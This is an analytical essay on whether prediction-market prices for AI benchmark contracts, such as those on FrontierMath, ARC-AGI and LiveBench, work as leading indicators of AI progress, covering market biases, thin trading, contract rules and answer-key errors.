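# Prediction-Market Odds on AI Benchmarks as Leading Indicators of Wider Capability Progress

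## Contracts on AI benchmarks and the claim that their prices lead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Prediction markets, where people trade claims about future events, list contracts on the scores. A contract might pay $1 if any AI system reaches 90% on a hard mathematics test by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. When it trades at 40 cents, readers commonly take the price to mean a 40% chance. Some also treat the price as an early sign of wider AI progress. If the odds on one test jump, they expect gains to follow on other tests, and perhaps in real work.

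In 2007, before these contracts existed, a group of scholars that included the economist Kenneth Arrow and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". Asterisk (2026) recounts this in an essay on what the markets have delivered since. Its author built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs an AI forecasting company. The author lists early knowledge of when AI will pass major milestones among the benefits that markets could bring, but examined the AI contracts now on offer and judged them too poor to help anyone with a decision.

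### Benchmarks and saturation

Most benchmark scores are percentages of tasks solved. A score depends on both the model and its harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools and memory. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. On a test of 100 questions, systems scoring 98% and 97% differ by one answer, which could be due to a lucky guess or a mistake in the answer key. Mistakes in the key can also put the real ceiling below 100%. Similarly, when every system scores about zero, the test can't rank them and may not register real improvement. A benchmark is therefore informative for only a limited time, and so is a contract on it.

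A few tests appear often in these markets and in related research. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its Tiers 1–3 range from advanced undergraduate to early postdoctoral difficulty, and Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 expert-written questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. For each issue, the AI system writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works.

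ARC-AGI is a series of three tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these two tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3 is interactive. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it has 135 environments without instructions, so the player must explore, infer the rules and find a strategy, and untrained people must be able to solve every environment.

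METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for how an AI system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which its success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. The time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, but it becomes hard to estimate once a system can do nearly all the longest tasks in the collection.

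### From purchase to payout

A contract pays a fixed sum, $1 on the main platforms, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. On Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, one person offers to buy Yes and another offers to buy No, each at a price from 1 to 99 cents. Kalshi's *What is an Event Contract?* explains that a trade forms when the two offers add up to $1, and its *How are prices calculated?* gives the example of 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No. The person who turns out to be right receives the full dollar. Polymarket, which records trades on a blockchain and uses a dollar-backed token as money, also creates one Yes share and one No share for each $1. Users trade these shares with one another through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell.

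Suppose a Yes contract on a benchmark costs 40 cents and a trader puts the true chance at 50%. She values each contract at 50 cents, so she expects to gain 10 cents per contract, or $10 if she buys 100 for $40. In general, a buyer who puts the chance at *q* and pays the price *p* expects to gain *q* − *p* per contract, before fees and interest. A trader who puts the chance at 30% would buy No instead, since it costs 60 cents and he values it at 70. Buying Yes pushes its price up and buying No pushes it down, until nobody with money to spend thinks the price is worth the trouble to correct.

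The trader can sell her contracts before they settle. If a company announces a strong new model in March and the price rises to 65 cents, she can sell for $65 and keep a $25 profit, whatever the score turns out to be in December. Early sale is important to the claim that prices lead because it rewards the person who first sees that a score is going to rise, possibly months before any test confirms it, and so lets news affect the price before the event.

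Resolution is the decision, under the contract's written rules, on whether the event happened. Polymarket's rules name a source for the outcome, an end date and a treatment of edge cases. Anyone may then propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else has two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. A first dispute leads to a second proposal. If that is also disputed, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote, and the whole process takes four to six days. At Kalshi, a staff member decides, according to *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander's column on prediction markets at Astral Codex Ten. After resolution, each winning share is worth $1 and losing shares are worth nothing.

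Benchmark contracts come in two main kinds. A threshold contract pays if any system, or a named company's system, reaches a given score by a date. Kalshi listed a family of these early on. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), the US derivatives regulator's register, has a March 2025 entry for a contract on whether any AI model will score above a set level on ARC-AGI-2. A ranking contract pays if a named company's system leads a table on a date, whatever its score. Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* sets the terms of one such contract, which pays on the company whose model has the highest coding average on the LiveBench website at 10:00 a.m. New York time on the chosen day. The contract otherwise pays all or nothing, but companies that tie for first place split the dollar. The difference between the two kinds matters for tracking progress because a ranking contract can pay out on a day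 when no system has improved.

Manifold runs on play money called mana. New users get 1,000 mana, which they cannot convert to cash. Any user can open a market on any question, and whoever opens it also resolves it, although moderators overrule the decision in exceptional cases. Trades go first against other users' standing offers and then against an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The program draws on a pool of mana, and when the pool is small, a single large bet can move the odds a long way. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* argues that users have a reason to win mana because it works as a reputation system, in which a large balance marks its owner as a good forecaster.

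Markets with staggered dates convey more than a single contract because their prices give a distribution over when a model will reach a given score, which anyone can compare with a trend line. In a 2026 Manifold market on when a model would first reach a set score on ARC-AGI-3, traders gave a 15% chance that this would happen before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. These prices imply a 37% chance for the second half of 2026 and 29% for the first half of 2027.

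### Forecasts without prices

Metaculus, a forecasting website, often appears in the same news stories as these platforms, but Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market. Users submit probabilities rather than buying shares or staking money. They can revise their forecasts at any time and earn points based on the outcome. The site averages these forecasts into a Community Prediction, taking each forecast's age into account.

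Metaculus has no trading to correct its forecasts, so it needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a more obvious rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This rule rewards exaggeration. If she believes the chance is 80% and reports 80%, her average score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but if she reports 100%, it is 0.80.

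Expert surveys are even less like a market. Organisers choose a panel, ask everyone the same questions, and publish the median answer. That answer doesn't change until the next round, even if the field does, and respondents usually lose nothing by being wrong. Surveys and Metaculus can show whether people can forecast benchmark scores, but not whether a traded price moves early, which requires daily or hourly price records.

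### What it means to lead

Economists sort indicators of the business cycle by their timing. Permits for new houses tend to fall some months before a recession, which makes them a leading indicator. Industrial production falls as the economy contracts, so it is a coincident indicator. The average length of unemployment keeps rising after a recovery begins, so it is a lagging indicator.

A leading indicator must both change before what it is used to predict and improve the prediction. If housing permits contained no information beyond last quarter's growth figures, they would not help an economist who already had those figures.

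The price of a contract on an AI benchmark is a forecast of that benchmark's result. Whether it also predicts wider progress depends partly on what "wider" means, and there are at least three possibilities. The first is scores on other benchmarks, which are the easiest to check because they are dated numbers. The second is a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single estimate for each model. An index is steadier than any one test, but if it includes the benchmark that the contract pays on, some of the agreement between price and index is built in. The third is work outside tests, such as software that people use, research that holds up and tasks that firms hand over to AI. Most readers of the odds probably care about this third kind of progress, but it is the hardest to measure, and it depends on cost, reliability and firms' willingness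 to change their habits as well as on what the systems can do.

### The argument in five premises

Inferring wider progress from a contract's price requires all five of the following conditions. A price could fully meet the first two and still forecast only the result of its own benchmark.

1. *The price gives the probability of the event.* The case for this is an argument about profit. If a market did consistently worse than the best expert, says Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, anyone could get rich by betting on that expert's opinion, so either the market is as good as the expert or there is easy money lying about. For the premise to hold, someone must actually pick the money up. That takes traders who know the subject, a gain large enough to cover fees and the interest forgone, and enough money on offer to make the effort worthwhile. Numbers can be small: Struct's *AI model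 scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?*, a page that tracks a Polymarket contract, counted 189 traders in June 2026.

2. *The event is a fairly measured score.* The rules of the contract must pay on the ability that the benchmark is supposed to test. Models must not have met the questions in training, the harness must be comparable from one system to the next, and the scoring must stay put while the contract is open. It does not always stay put. ARC-AGI-3's scoring rules changed after the Manifold market on it had opened, and the market's creator announced in April 2026 that the new and more generous rules would decide the outcome. The choice of yardstick can be at fault too. Asterisk objects to Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI because they pay on Arena, a table that ranks models by users' votes and not by success at tasks.

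3. *The score moves with something common to other tests.* Nearly all benchmark scores have risen over the years, so any two of them will look related on a chart, much as the heights of two growing children do. The premise asks for more than a shared upward drift. Systems that do unexpectedly well on this benchmark, given when they came out, should also do unexpectedly well on others. In statistical terms there must be a common factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores, and the benchmark must have a high loading on it, which means that its scores follow that dimension closely.

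4. *The price moves before the other scores do.* Companies tend to publish results on many benchmarks together, on the day they release a model. If the price jumps that same day, it is coincident at best. To lead, it has to move earlier, and there are two ways it could. Traders might read public clues faster than other people, or some of them might know a result before its publication. Astral Codex Ten takes a relaxed view of the second: insider trading is bad for the other traders but good for those who only want the information. A test of the premise would need prices with time stamps and the dates on which the other scores became public.

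5. *It adds information that a trend line lacks.* Anyone can draw a line through past scores and extend it for nothing. One way to put the premise is to predict a later score *y* from the trend and the price together, as *y* = *a* + *b* × trend + *c* × price + error, and ask whether *c* differs from zero and whether the forecasts come out closer to the truth, on data that played no part in the fitting, than those from the trend alone. Markets on interest rates show how a price can be right and still add little. Asterisk found that such contracts mostly repeat what futures prices and professional economists already provide, with quicker updates as the main gain. For benchmark contracts the rival is cruder, a straight line or an S-shaped curve, but traders can see that line too, and a price that merely copied it would leave *c* at zero.

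## Turning a contract's price into a probability

A contract's price settles where orders for Yes and No balance. Those orders depend on what traders believe, how much money they have, and how much of it they will risk, so a price of 40 cents could in principle result from many different sets of beliefs.

### Beliefs, wealth and attitudes to risk

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, describe a simple market in which the price does equal the traders' average belief. Each trader has logarithmic utility, which means that doubling her wealth adds the same satisfaction whether she starts with $100 or $10,000. If she has wealth *y*, puts the chance at *q* and faces the price *p*, she does best to buy

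*x* = *y* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

contracts, where a negative *x* means that she buys No. At 40 cents, a trader with $1,000 who puts the chance at 50% wants 417 Yes contracts, and one with $1,000 who puts it at 30% wants 417 No contracts. The two orders match, so the price stays at 40 cents, which is also the average of 50% and 30%.

The result holds for any number of traders, provided that wealth is unrelated to belief, nobody is big enough to move the price alone, and nobody uses the contract as insurance. Each condition can fail. For example, an engineer paid in an AI company's shares might buy No at a poor price because No pays out if progress is disappointing. When wealth and belief are correlated, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth. If a trader with $1,000 puts the chance at 50% and one with $9,000 puts it at 20%, the price is 23 cents, though the simple average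 is 35%. The weighted average could be the better forecast if the second trader got rich by forecasting well.

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, shows how much the meaning of a price depends on traders' attitudes to risk. The traders in his model care only about expected profit, so each spends her whole budget on whichever side looks too cheap. At a price of 25 cents, a dollar buys four Yes contracts or one and a third No contracts, so three dollars must go on No for every dollar on Yes to make the numbers of contracts match. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, a quarter of the traders put the chance above 25% and three quarters put it below. The price reveals only that split, so the mean belief could be anywhere from about 6%, if the three quarters think the event impossible and the others are barely above 25%, to about 44%, if the three quarters are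 just under 25% and the others are certain. In general, at a price *p*, the mean lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this a worst case, since it requires people to bet everything on a slight edge. They simulated traders with ordinary caution whose beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, and the price was typically within one point of the mean belief. The gap between price and mean belief was very small between 20 and 80 cents and largest near zero and $1. They also compared market prices with 1.4 million probability estimates from a contest on American football games. The prices were close to the contestants' average estimate, and where the two differed, the prices were further from 50%.

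This evidence favours reading a mid-range price as roughly the traders' average belief, though the gap between the two grows as traders disagree more, and they may disagree a good deal about AI. Even an exact measure of the average belief could be wrong, because averaging tends to cancel out independent mistakes but not a mistake that everyone shares, such as one from reading the same false rumour.

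### The spread and fees

A market usually has two prices at once, one for buying and one for selling. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi in May 2025, a contract on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.3%. A trader could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. Together these cost $1.04, and the extra 4 cents is the bid–ask spread, the gap between the best prices for immediately buying Yes (32 cents) and selling it (28 cents). The site displayed 28%, the price of the last trade, while the midpoint between the buying and selling prices was 30%.

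Fees widen the gap. At the time, Kalshi charged the person who accepted an offer 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) per contract, rounding up the total. The fee on the 32-cent Yes is 1.5 cents, so buying it makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of high inflation above 33.5%. The fee on the 72-cent No is 1.4 cents, so its buyer must put that chance below 26.6%. Traders whose estimates fall between those figures have no reason to accept either offer, so the displayed price can be anywhere in a band of about seven points without anyone trading to correct it. They could still post their own offers inside the band and wait.

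The form of the fee also affects the price. In Whelan's model in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, a trading fee that is equal on both sides leaves the price at the true probability, while a fee on winnings generally does not. Struct listed no fees for Polymarket's contract on any model reaching 90% on FrontierMath before 2027, so the spread is the main cost of trading it.

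### Money tied up until the end date

Suppose a contract with a year to run trades at 3 cents, and a trader is sure the event will not happen. She can buy No for 97 cents and collect $1, a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4% (a rate chosen for illustration) and the platform pays no interest on her stake, the account is the better choice. No would have to cost 96.2 cents or less to match the account. Any Yes price up to about 3.8 cents is therefore compatible with a true chance of zero.

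Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, turn this into a general rule. Let *b* be the amount a dollar would grow to elsewhere by the end date, so *b* is 1.04 here. A trader who cares only about expected profit will buy Yes if her belief *q* is above *p* × *b*, buy No if *q* is below 1 − (1 − *p*) × *b*, and otherwise stay out. At 90 cents the limits are 89.6% and 93.6%. Most traders who stay out think the price is slightly too low, because buying Yes on a likely event takes more money up front than buying No. Without their purchases the price falls, and the reverse happens with unlikely events, so prices at both ends drift towards 50 cents.

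The pattern appeared in their data on 1,787 markets lasting more than a month, with over 500,000 transactions. Prices were reasonably calibrated when little time remained, but significantly biased for distant events. But the model assumes that traders hold to the end. Someone who expects to sell next month ties up her money for less time, which should weaken the effect.

Lost interest matters much more for some benchmark contracts than for others, depending on how long they have left to run. A trader who buys in January on a question that closes in December gives up almost a year's interest. With six weeks left, the interest at 4% a year is about half a cent on the dollar, which is too little to matter.

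### Long shots

Bettors have long paid too much for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi in 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, counting fees, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Ten days of interest is too small to explain much of this bias. Their model reproduces it with only modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overrate small chances.

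An error of a few percentage points has a large effect on returns when a contract's price is low. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% before fees. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time is off by a similar amount but earns buyers only about 3%. Results for the same price also vary between studies of the same exchange. Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* puts the win rate of 5-cent Kalshi contracts at 4.18%, a loss of 16%.

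The evidence from Polymarket is less clear, because the result depends on how purchases are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million trades to calculate what each purchase would have earned if held until the contract resolved. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally. When every dollar counted equally, they lost 19%, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Polymarket groups related contracts under a common heading, such as the candidates in an election, and when every heading counted equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Returns were worst for headings with many contracts and for those that attracted the most money.

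Their Technology category is the nearest match to benchmark contracts. Cheap contracts there lost 21% when each counted equally, and expensive ones gained 0.8%. If a 5-cent contract followed that average, its true chance would be about 4%. The difference is too small to matter to a reader who only wants to know whether an event is unlikely, but it matters to someone who sees a price rise from 2 cents to 4 and concludes that the chance has doubled, since much of both prices may be bias and forgone interest. Struct's record of the 2025 version of the 90% FrontierMath contract shows the extreme case. In one of the last trades, a person bought 3,660 Yes shares at a tenth of a cent each, or $3.66 in all, which is too little money to treat the price as a considered estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance.

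### Thin trading

When a market has few open offers, a modest order can use them up. Suppose Yes contracts worth $100 are on offer at 66 cents, $150 at 68 and $200 at 71. An order for $450 takes all of them and moves the price of the last trade by 5 cents. If the buyer had no new information, a better-informed trader could profit by reversing the move. She would make at most 5 cents on each of about 650 contracts, or $33, and less once her own trading pushed the price back. That might be too little to justify an expert's time.

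Something like this seems to have happened in May 2026 on Polymarket's page *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026). The contract on a score of 60% or more stood at 66 cents in a copy of the page from 15 May and at 59 cents in a copy from 17 May, after only $866 of further trading. Another copy from 17 May showed 61 cents with the volume unchanged, so the quote had apparently moved without a trade, which can happen when someone posts or withdraws an offer. There may have been real news in those two days, but the price change alone cannot establish that.

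The table sets the trading in such contracts beside some political questions.

| Question | Volume | Traders | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OpenAI scores 70% or more on FrontierMath by June 2026 | $9,748 by mid-May | – | Polymarket |
| OpenAI scores 60% or more on FrontierMath by June 2026 | $24,917 by mid-May | – | Polymarket |
| Any model scores 90% on FrontierMath before 2027 | $58,279 by June 2026 | 189 | Struct |
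| Any model scores 90% on FrontierMath in 2025 | $191,000 | 365 | Struct |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | $2.07 million | – | Struct |
| US ban on TikTok | $145 million | – | Asterisk |
| US government shutdown | $288 million | – | Asterisk |

The shutdown questions drew more than 11,000 times the volume of the 60% contract. Even within AI, the ranking contract on Anthropic drew far more than any of the threshold contracts. These volumes are approximate, since sites that copy Polymarket's data sometimes report different figures. Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* lists a volume of $155,000, while Struct lists $191,000 for the same contract.

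Volume also exaggerates how much money backs a price. It counts a share again each time someone trades it, whereas open interest counts only the contracts that people still hold. The tracker pages give no open interest for the FrontierMath contracts, but Struct put the liquidity of the 2026 contract, roughly the money in standing offers, at $6,352. These figures do not support Polymarket's claim that its volume of $34,665 across the OpenAI contracts helps ensure that "a deep pool of market participants" informs the odds.

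### Whether a small market can be accurate

A market with little money in it can still forecast well. The logarithmic model does not depend on the size of the stakes, and a few informed people may be enough to set a good price. In the 2003 football contest, the organisers' mock entrants submitted market prices as their forecasts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that the entrants using prices from a real-money exchange and a play-money exchange finished seventh and ninth among almost 2,000 contestants. If play money can produce forecasts that good, a $25,000 market should be able to as well.

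Bürgi and colleagues found a similar pattern on Kalshi. The median contract in their sample had $8,982 of trading, less than either OpenAI contract, and prices across the sample predicted outcomes fairly well. They divided the contracts into fifths by volume and found the long-shot bias in every fifth. It was strongest in the fifth with the least trading, but among the other four, more volume brought no clear improvement. However, they had already dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents, so the sample leaves out the thinnest markets.

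Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket only partly supports trusting prices in small markets. It found no statistically significant link between volume and accuracy in markets that lasted less than 90 days, but in longer ones, higher volume went with better forecasts. Benchmark contracts often run longer than 90 days. The OpenAI contracts opened on 29 January and ran for five months, and the 2026 contract on a 90% score opened in November 2025. Asterisk also describes Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19, which averaged $8,000 and had several bad misses. One on German case numbers was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it paid out. This one case proves little, since some events priced at 3% will happen, but it shows the danger of trusting a low price that few people have examined.

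*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) also points out that good average accuracy does not guarantee calibration in every price range. Manipulation is a further worry in a market that a few hundred dollars can move. Page and Clemen cite a successful attempt on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an early exchange for election bets, although *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting*, a review of the research, calls such markets "impervious to manipulation". A small benchmark market may well be right, but its price gives a reader less reason to believe so than the same price in a market where mistakes are expensive.

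### From two prices to a forecast score

The two OpenAI contracts allow a fuller calculation because they set different thresholds for the same score. Each paid out if any OpenAI GPT model reached its threshold on Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3 by 30 June 2026. On 15 May, when OpenAI's best score was 52.4%, Polymarket's price was 66 cents for 60% or more and 25 cents for 70% or more.

If the prices are probabilities, subtraction gives three bands:

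- Below 60%: 1 − 0.66 = 34%.
- From 60% to just under 70%: 0.66 − 0.25 = 41%.
- 70% or more: 25%.

The median is the score that OpenAI's best model was as likely to reach as to miss. It must lie in the middle band, since the chance of reaching 60% was above one half and the chance of reaching 70% was below it. The prices alone cannot locate it any more exactly. The simplest assumption is linear interpolation, which treats every score within the band as equally likely. The chance must fall by 16 points, from 66% to 50%, out of the 41 points in the band, so

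median = 60 + 10 × (0.66 − 0.50) / (0.66 − 0.25) = 63.9%.

Another reasonable assumption is that the chance of reaching a score falls by the same proportion with each extra point. This puts more of the probability near 60% and gives a median of 62.9%. Calculating a mean would require further guesses about how probability is spread within the outer bands, particularly above 70%.

An error of 5 cents in either price shifts the linear median by up to about a point, and errors in both can shift it further:

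| Price for 60% or more | Price for 70% or more | Median score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 66 cents | 25 cents | 63.9% |
| 61 cents | 25 cents | 63.1% |
| 71 cents | 25 cents | 64.6% |
| 66 cents | 20 cents | 63.5% |
| 66 cents | 30 cents | 64.4% |
| 61 cents | 20 cents | 62.7% |
| 71 cents | 30 cents | 65.1% |

A small error in the prices shifts the median by only a small part of the ten points of score between the two contracts. The bands are more sensitive to such errors. The middle band's probability is the difference between the two prices, so if one price is 5 cents too high and the other 5 cents too low, the true probability could be 31% or 51% instead of 41%.

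Known biases probably shift the median only slightly. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that, across Polymarket, buyers lost most at around 20–25 cents and gained most at around 60. If the true chances here were 68% and 23%, the median would be almost unchanged at 64.0%, while the middle band's probability would rise to 45%. Manski's worst case would shift the median much more. On his assumptions, the mean belief behind the 66-cent price could be anywhere from 44% to 88%, and at 44% the median would fall below 60%.

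The 17 May prices of 59 and 24 cents give a median forecast of 62.6%, down 1.3 points in two days. A 5-cent error in both prices would produce a change of about the same size. A reader following the forecast daily would need to see a larger or lasting move before treating it as news about AI.

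## What has to happen for a contract to pay

A contract's price can give the right probability for an event that has little to do with AI capability. Whether the price tracks capability depends on the contract's rules and on what happens to the benchmark between the first trade and the payout.

### Leading a table while nobody improves

One version of Kalshi's ranking contract on LiveBench coding closes on 31 December 2026. The coding average covers generating and completing code. Later revisions of the table do not affect the contract. According to SUN MEDIA's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in late August with 85.99, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 83.94, and traders were bidding almost 60 cents for Anthropic.

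If no company releases a better coding model before the deadline, Anthropic wins with the same 85.99, and its contract goes from 60 cents to $1 even though the best model is no better than it was in August. If Anthropic reaches 95 in November and OpenAI reaches 96 in December, coding ability has jumped, but the Anthropic contract is worth nothing. The price depends only on the chance that Anthropic outscores every rival, and adding ten points to every score leaves that chance unchanged. Adding up the prices for all the companies doesn't show how high the scores are either, since the total stays near $1 regardless.

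A company can also lose the lead for reasons unrelated to its model's ability. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July with safety filters that sometimes block harmless coding requests. A stricter filter could move Anthropic out of first place even if the underlying model stayed the same.

Kalshi listed nine companies, and if an unlisted one leads at the deadline, all nine contracts expire worthless. This could happen, since Abacus.AI, which had no contract, held fifth place with 82.47. It built its model by further training Kimi K3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 itself was ninth. An unnamed panel of eight put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If that is right, fair prices for the nine companies add up to 90.5 cents, and rescaling them to 100% would overstate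 Anthropic's chance as 66% instead of 60%. The panel also gave Anthropic only 35%, slightly less than OpenAI, but it is hard to say whether the panel or the traders deserve more trust without knowing who the panelists are.

### Ratings without a fixed scale

A threshold contract needs a score that means the same thing on different dates. Ratings on Arena, the vote-based table behind Kalshi's weekly contracts, do not meet this requirement. Users pick the better of two unlabelled answers, and the site turns their votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of votes for A, leaving out ties, is

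1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400)).

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above is expected to win about 76%. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 300 to every rating wouldn't change any prediction. A rating of 1,600 therefore has no meaning until the operator fixes a reference point.

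The operator could hold one old model's rating constant so that newer ratings measure progress against it. But few people keep voting on a model that is several years old, so it has to be compared with the newest one through a chain of models in between, and errors build up along the chain. The questions users ask also change. Contracts on the gap between two named models would make more sense, but they would again measure relative standing.

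### Ninety per cent on "the FrontierMath Exam"

Polymarket's contract on FrontierMath pays if a "state-of-the-art (SOTA) AI model" scores at least 90% on "the FrontierMath Exam" by the end of 2026. The contract stood at 23 cents in mid-May, according to a copy of Polymarket's page. The rules make Epoch AI the primary source but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting", so the condition may be less firm than a percentage score makes it look.

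Epoch publishes one FrontierMath score for Tiers 1–3 and another for Tier 4, but the contract's rules do not mention tiers, so it is unclear which score counts. The 2025 edition of the contract, as Accrue reproduces it, had the same gap. In May the leading scores were far below 90% on both sets, so the gap seemed unimportant: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 52.4% on Tiers 1–3, and a multi-agent system from Google DeepMind had 47.9% on Tier 4. Even so, a single price can't show the chance of success on each set. If traders thought either score was equally likely to count, a price of 23 cents could mean a 40% chance of success on one set and 6% on the other, since 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.23.

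The problems then changed. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The review began after OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspect problems, and mathematicians then checked them one by one.

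The corrected set came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, and left 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

### The ceiling that errors create

When the answer key is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. If all 147 faulty problems had wrong keys, a system that solved every problem correctly would have scored 203 out of 350, or 58%, on the original set. The highest possible score may have been somewhat higher, because a model can make the same mistake that produced the wrong key, but 90% was almost certainly impossible. The people who bought Yes at 23 cents in May therefore needed models to improve, Epoch to repair the test, and the contract to follow the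 repaired version.

Some forecasters had suspected a ceiling on scores but put it much too high. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. One reason listed against a Yes was that the "error rate is probably 10%", which would still have left a score of 85% possible.

When Epoch corrected the answer key, scores rose for models that had not changed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4, though this consultancy article takes many of its figures from a secondary leaderboard. A rough count makes the increase plausible. Epoch scores models on the private problems, and Tier 4 seems to have had 48 of these originally and has 41 now. A score of 35.4% is 17 right answers out of 48. If GPT-5.5 had already solved all 12 corrected problems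 without getting credit, and had solved none of the seven that Epoch removed, its new total would be 29 out of 41, or 71%, which is within about one problem of the reported figure.

Coding tests can have a similar ceiling. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro and found broken tasks in both. A task's tests may require a detail that the written issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails. If 50 of 500 tasks were broken in this way, a contract on a score of 90% would pay only if a system solved all the other 450. A contract on 92% could pay only if a system matched the unstated details by luck or had been trained on the official solutions, neither of which would show better coding.

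### A price that moved with the answer key

Polymarket's two contracts on OpenAI's FrontierMath score had better rules than the 90% contract because they named the tiers and the leaderboard and counted only studies on the leaderboard. But their rules didn't cover changes to the problems, and their prices swung widely in the spring.

| Date | 60% or more | 70% or more | 90% before 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
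| 18 April | 62 cents | 23 cents | 21.5 cents |
| 25 April | 24 cents | 7 cents | 17 cents |
| Mid-May | 66 cents | 25 cents | 23 cents |

The April prices come from Orrery's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 60% on the FrontierMath Exam?* and its pages for the 70% and 90% contracts. The April drop fits the release of GPT-5.5 that month, since GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%, below both OpenAI thresholds. The rebound fits Epoch's notice of 11 May. Markets this small make it hard to be sure of either cause, and some traders may have been waiting for GPT-5.6. People also interpreted the notice differently, and the commentary on Polymarket's page for the 90% contract described it as a sign that Epoch might revise scores downward.

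If the notice did cause the rebound, the price of the 60% contract nearly tripled because traders learned that the answer key was wrong. The rise would not have been an early sign of better AI, although the traders would have been right about the payout. Digital Applied reports a score of 87.7% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the corrected Tiers 1–3. If Epoch's own table showed a similar figure before the end of June, a model that OpenAI had released in April passed both thresholds. The median forecast in mid-May had been about 64%. Struct's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 70% on the FrontierMath Exam?* lists only 55 traders on the 70% contract, which was still open when the corrected set came out.

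The higher scores were arguably informative, but only about the past, since they showed that GPT-5.5 had already been better at mathematics than its published score suggested. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on the corrected set are higher across the board, while the rankings are similar. A ranking contract on FrontierMath would probably have paid out on the same company before and after the correction, so ranking contracts have an advantage when a test is faulty but roughly fair between models.

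### Whether the 90% contract should pay

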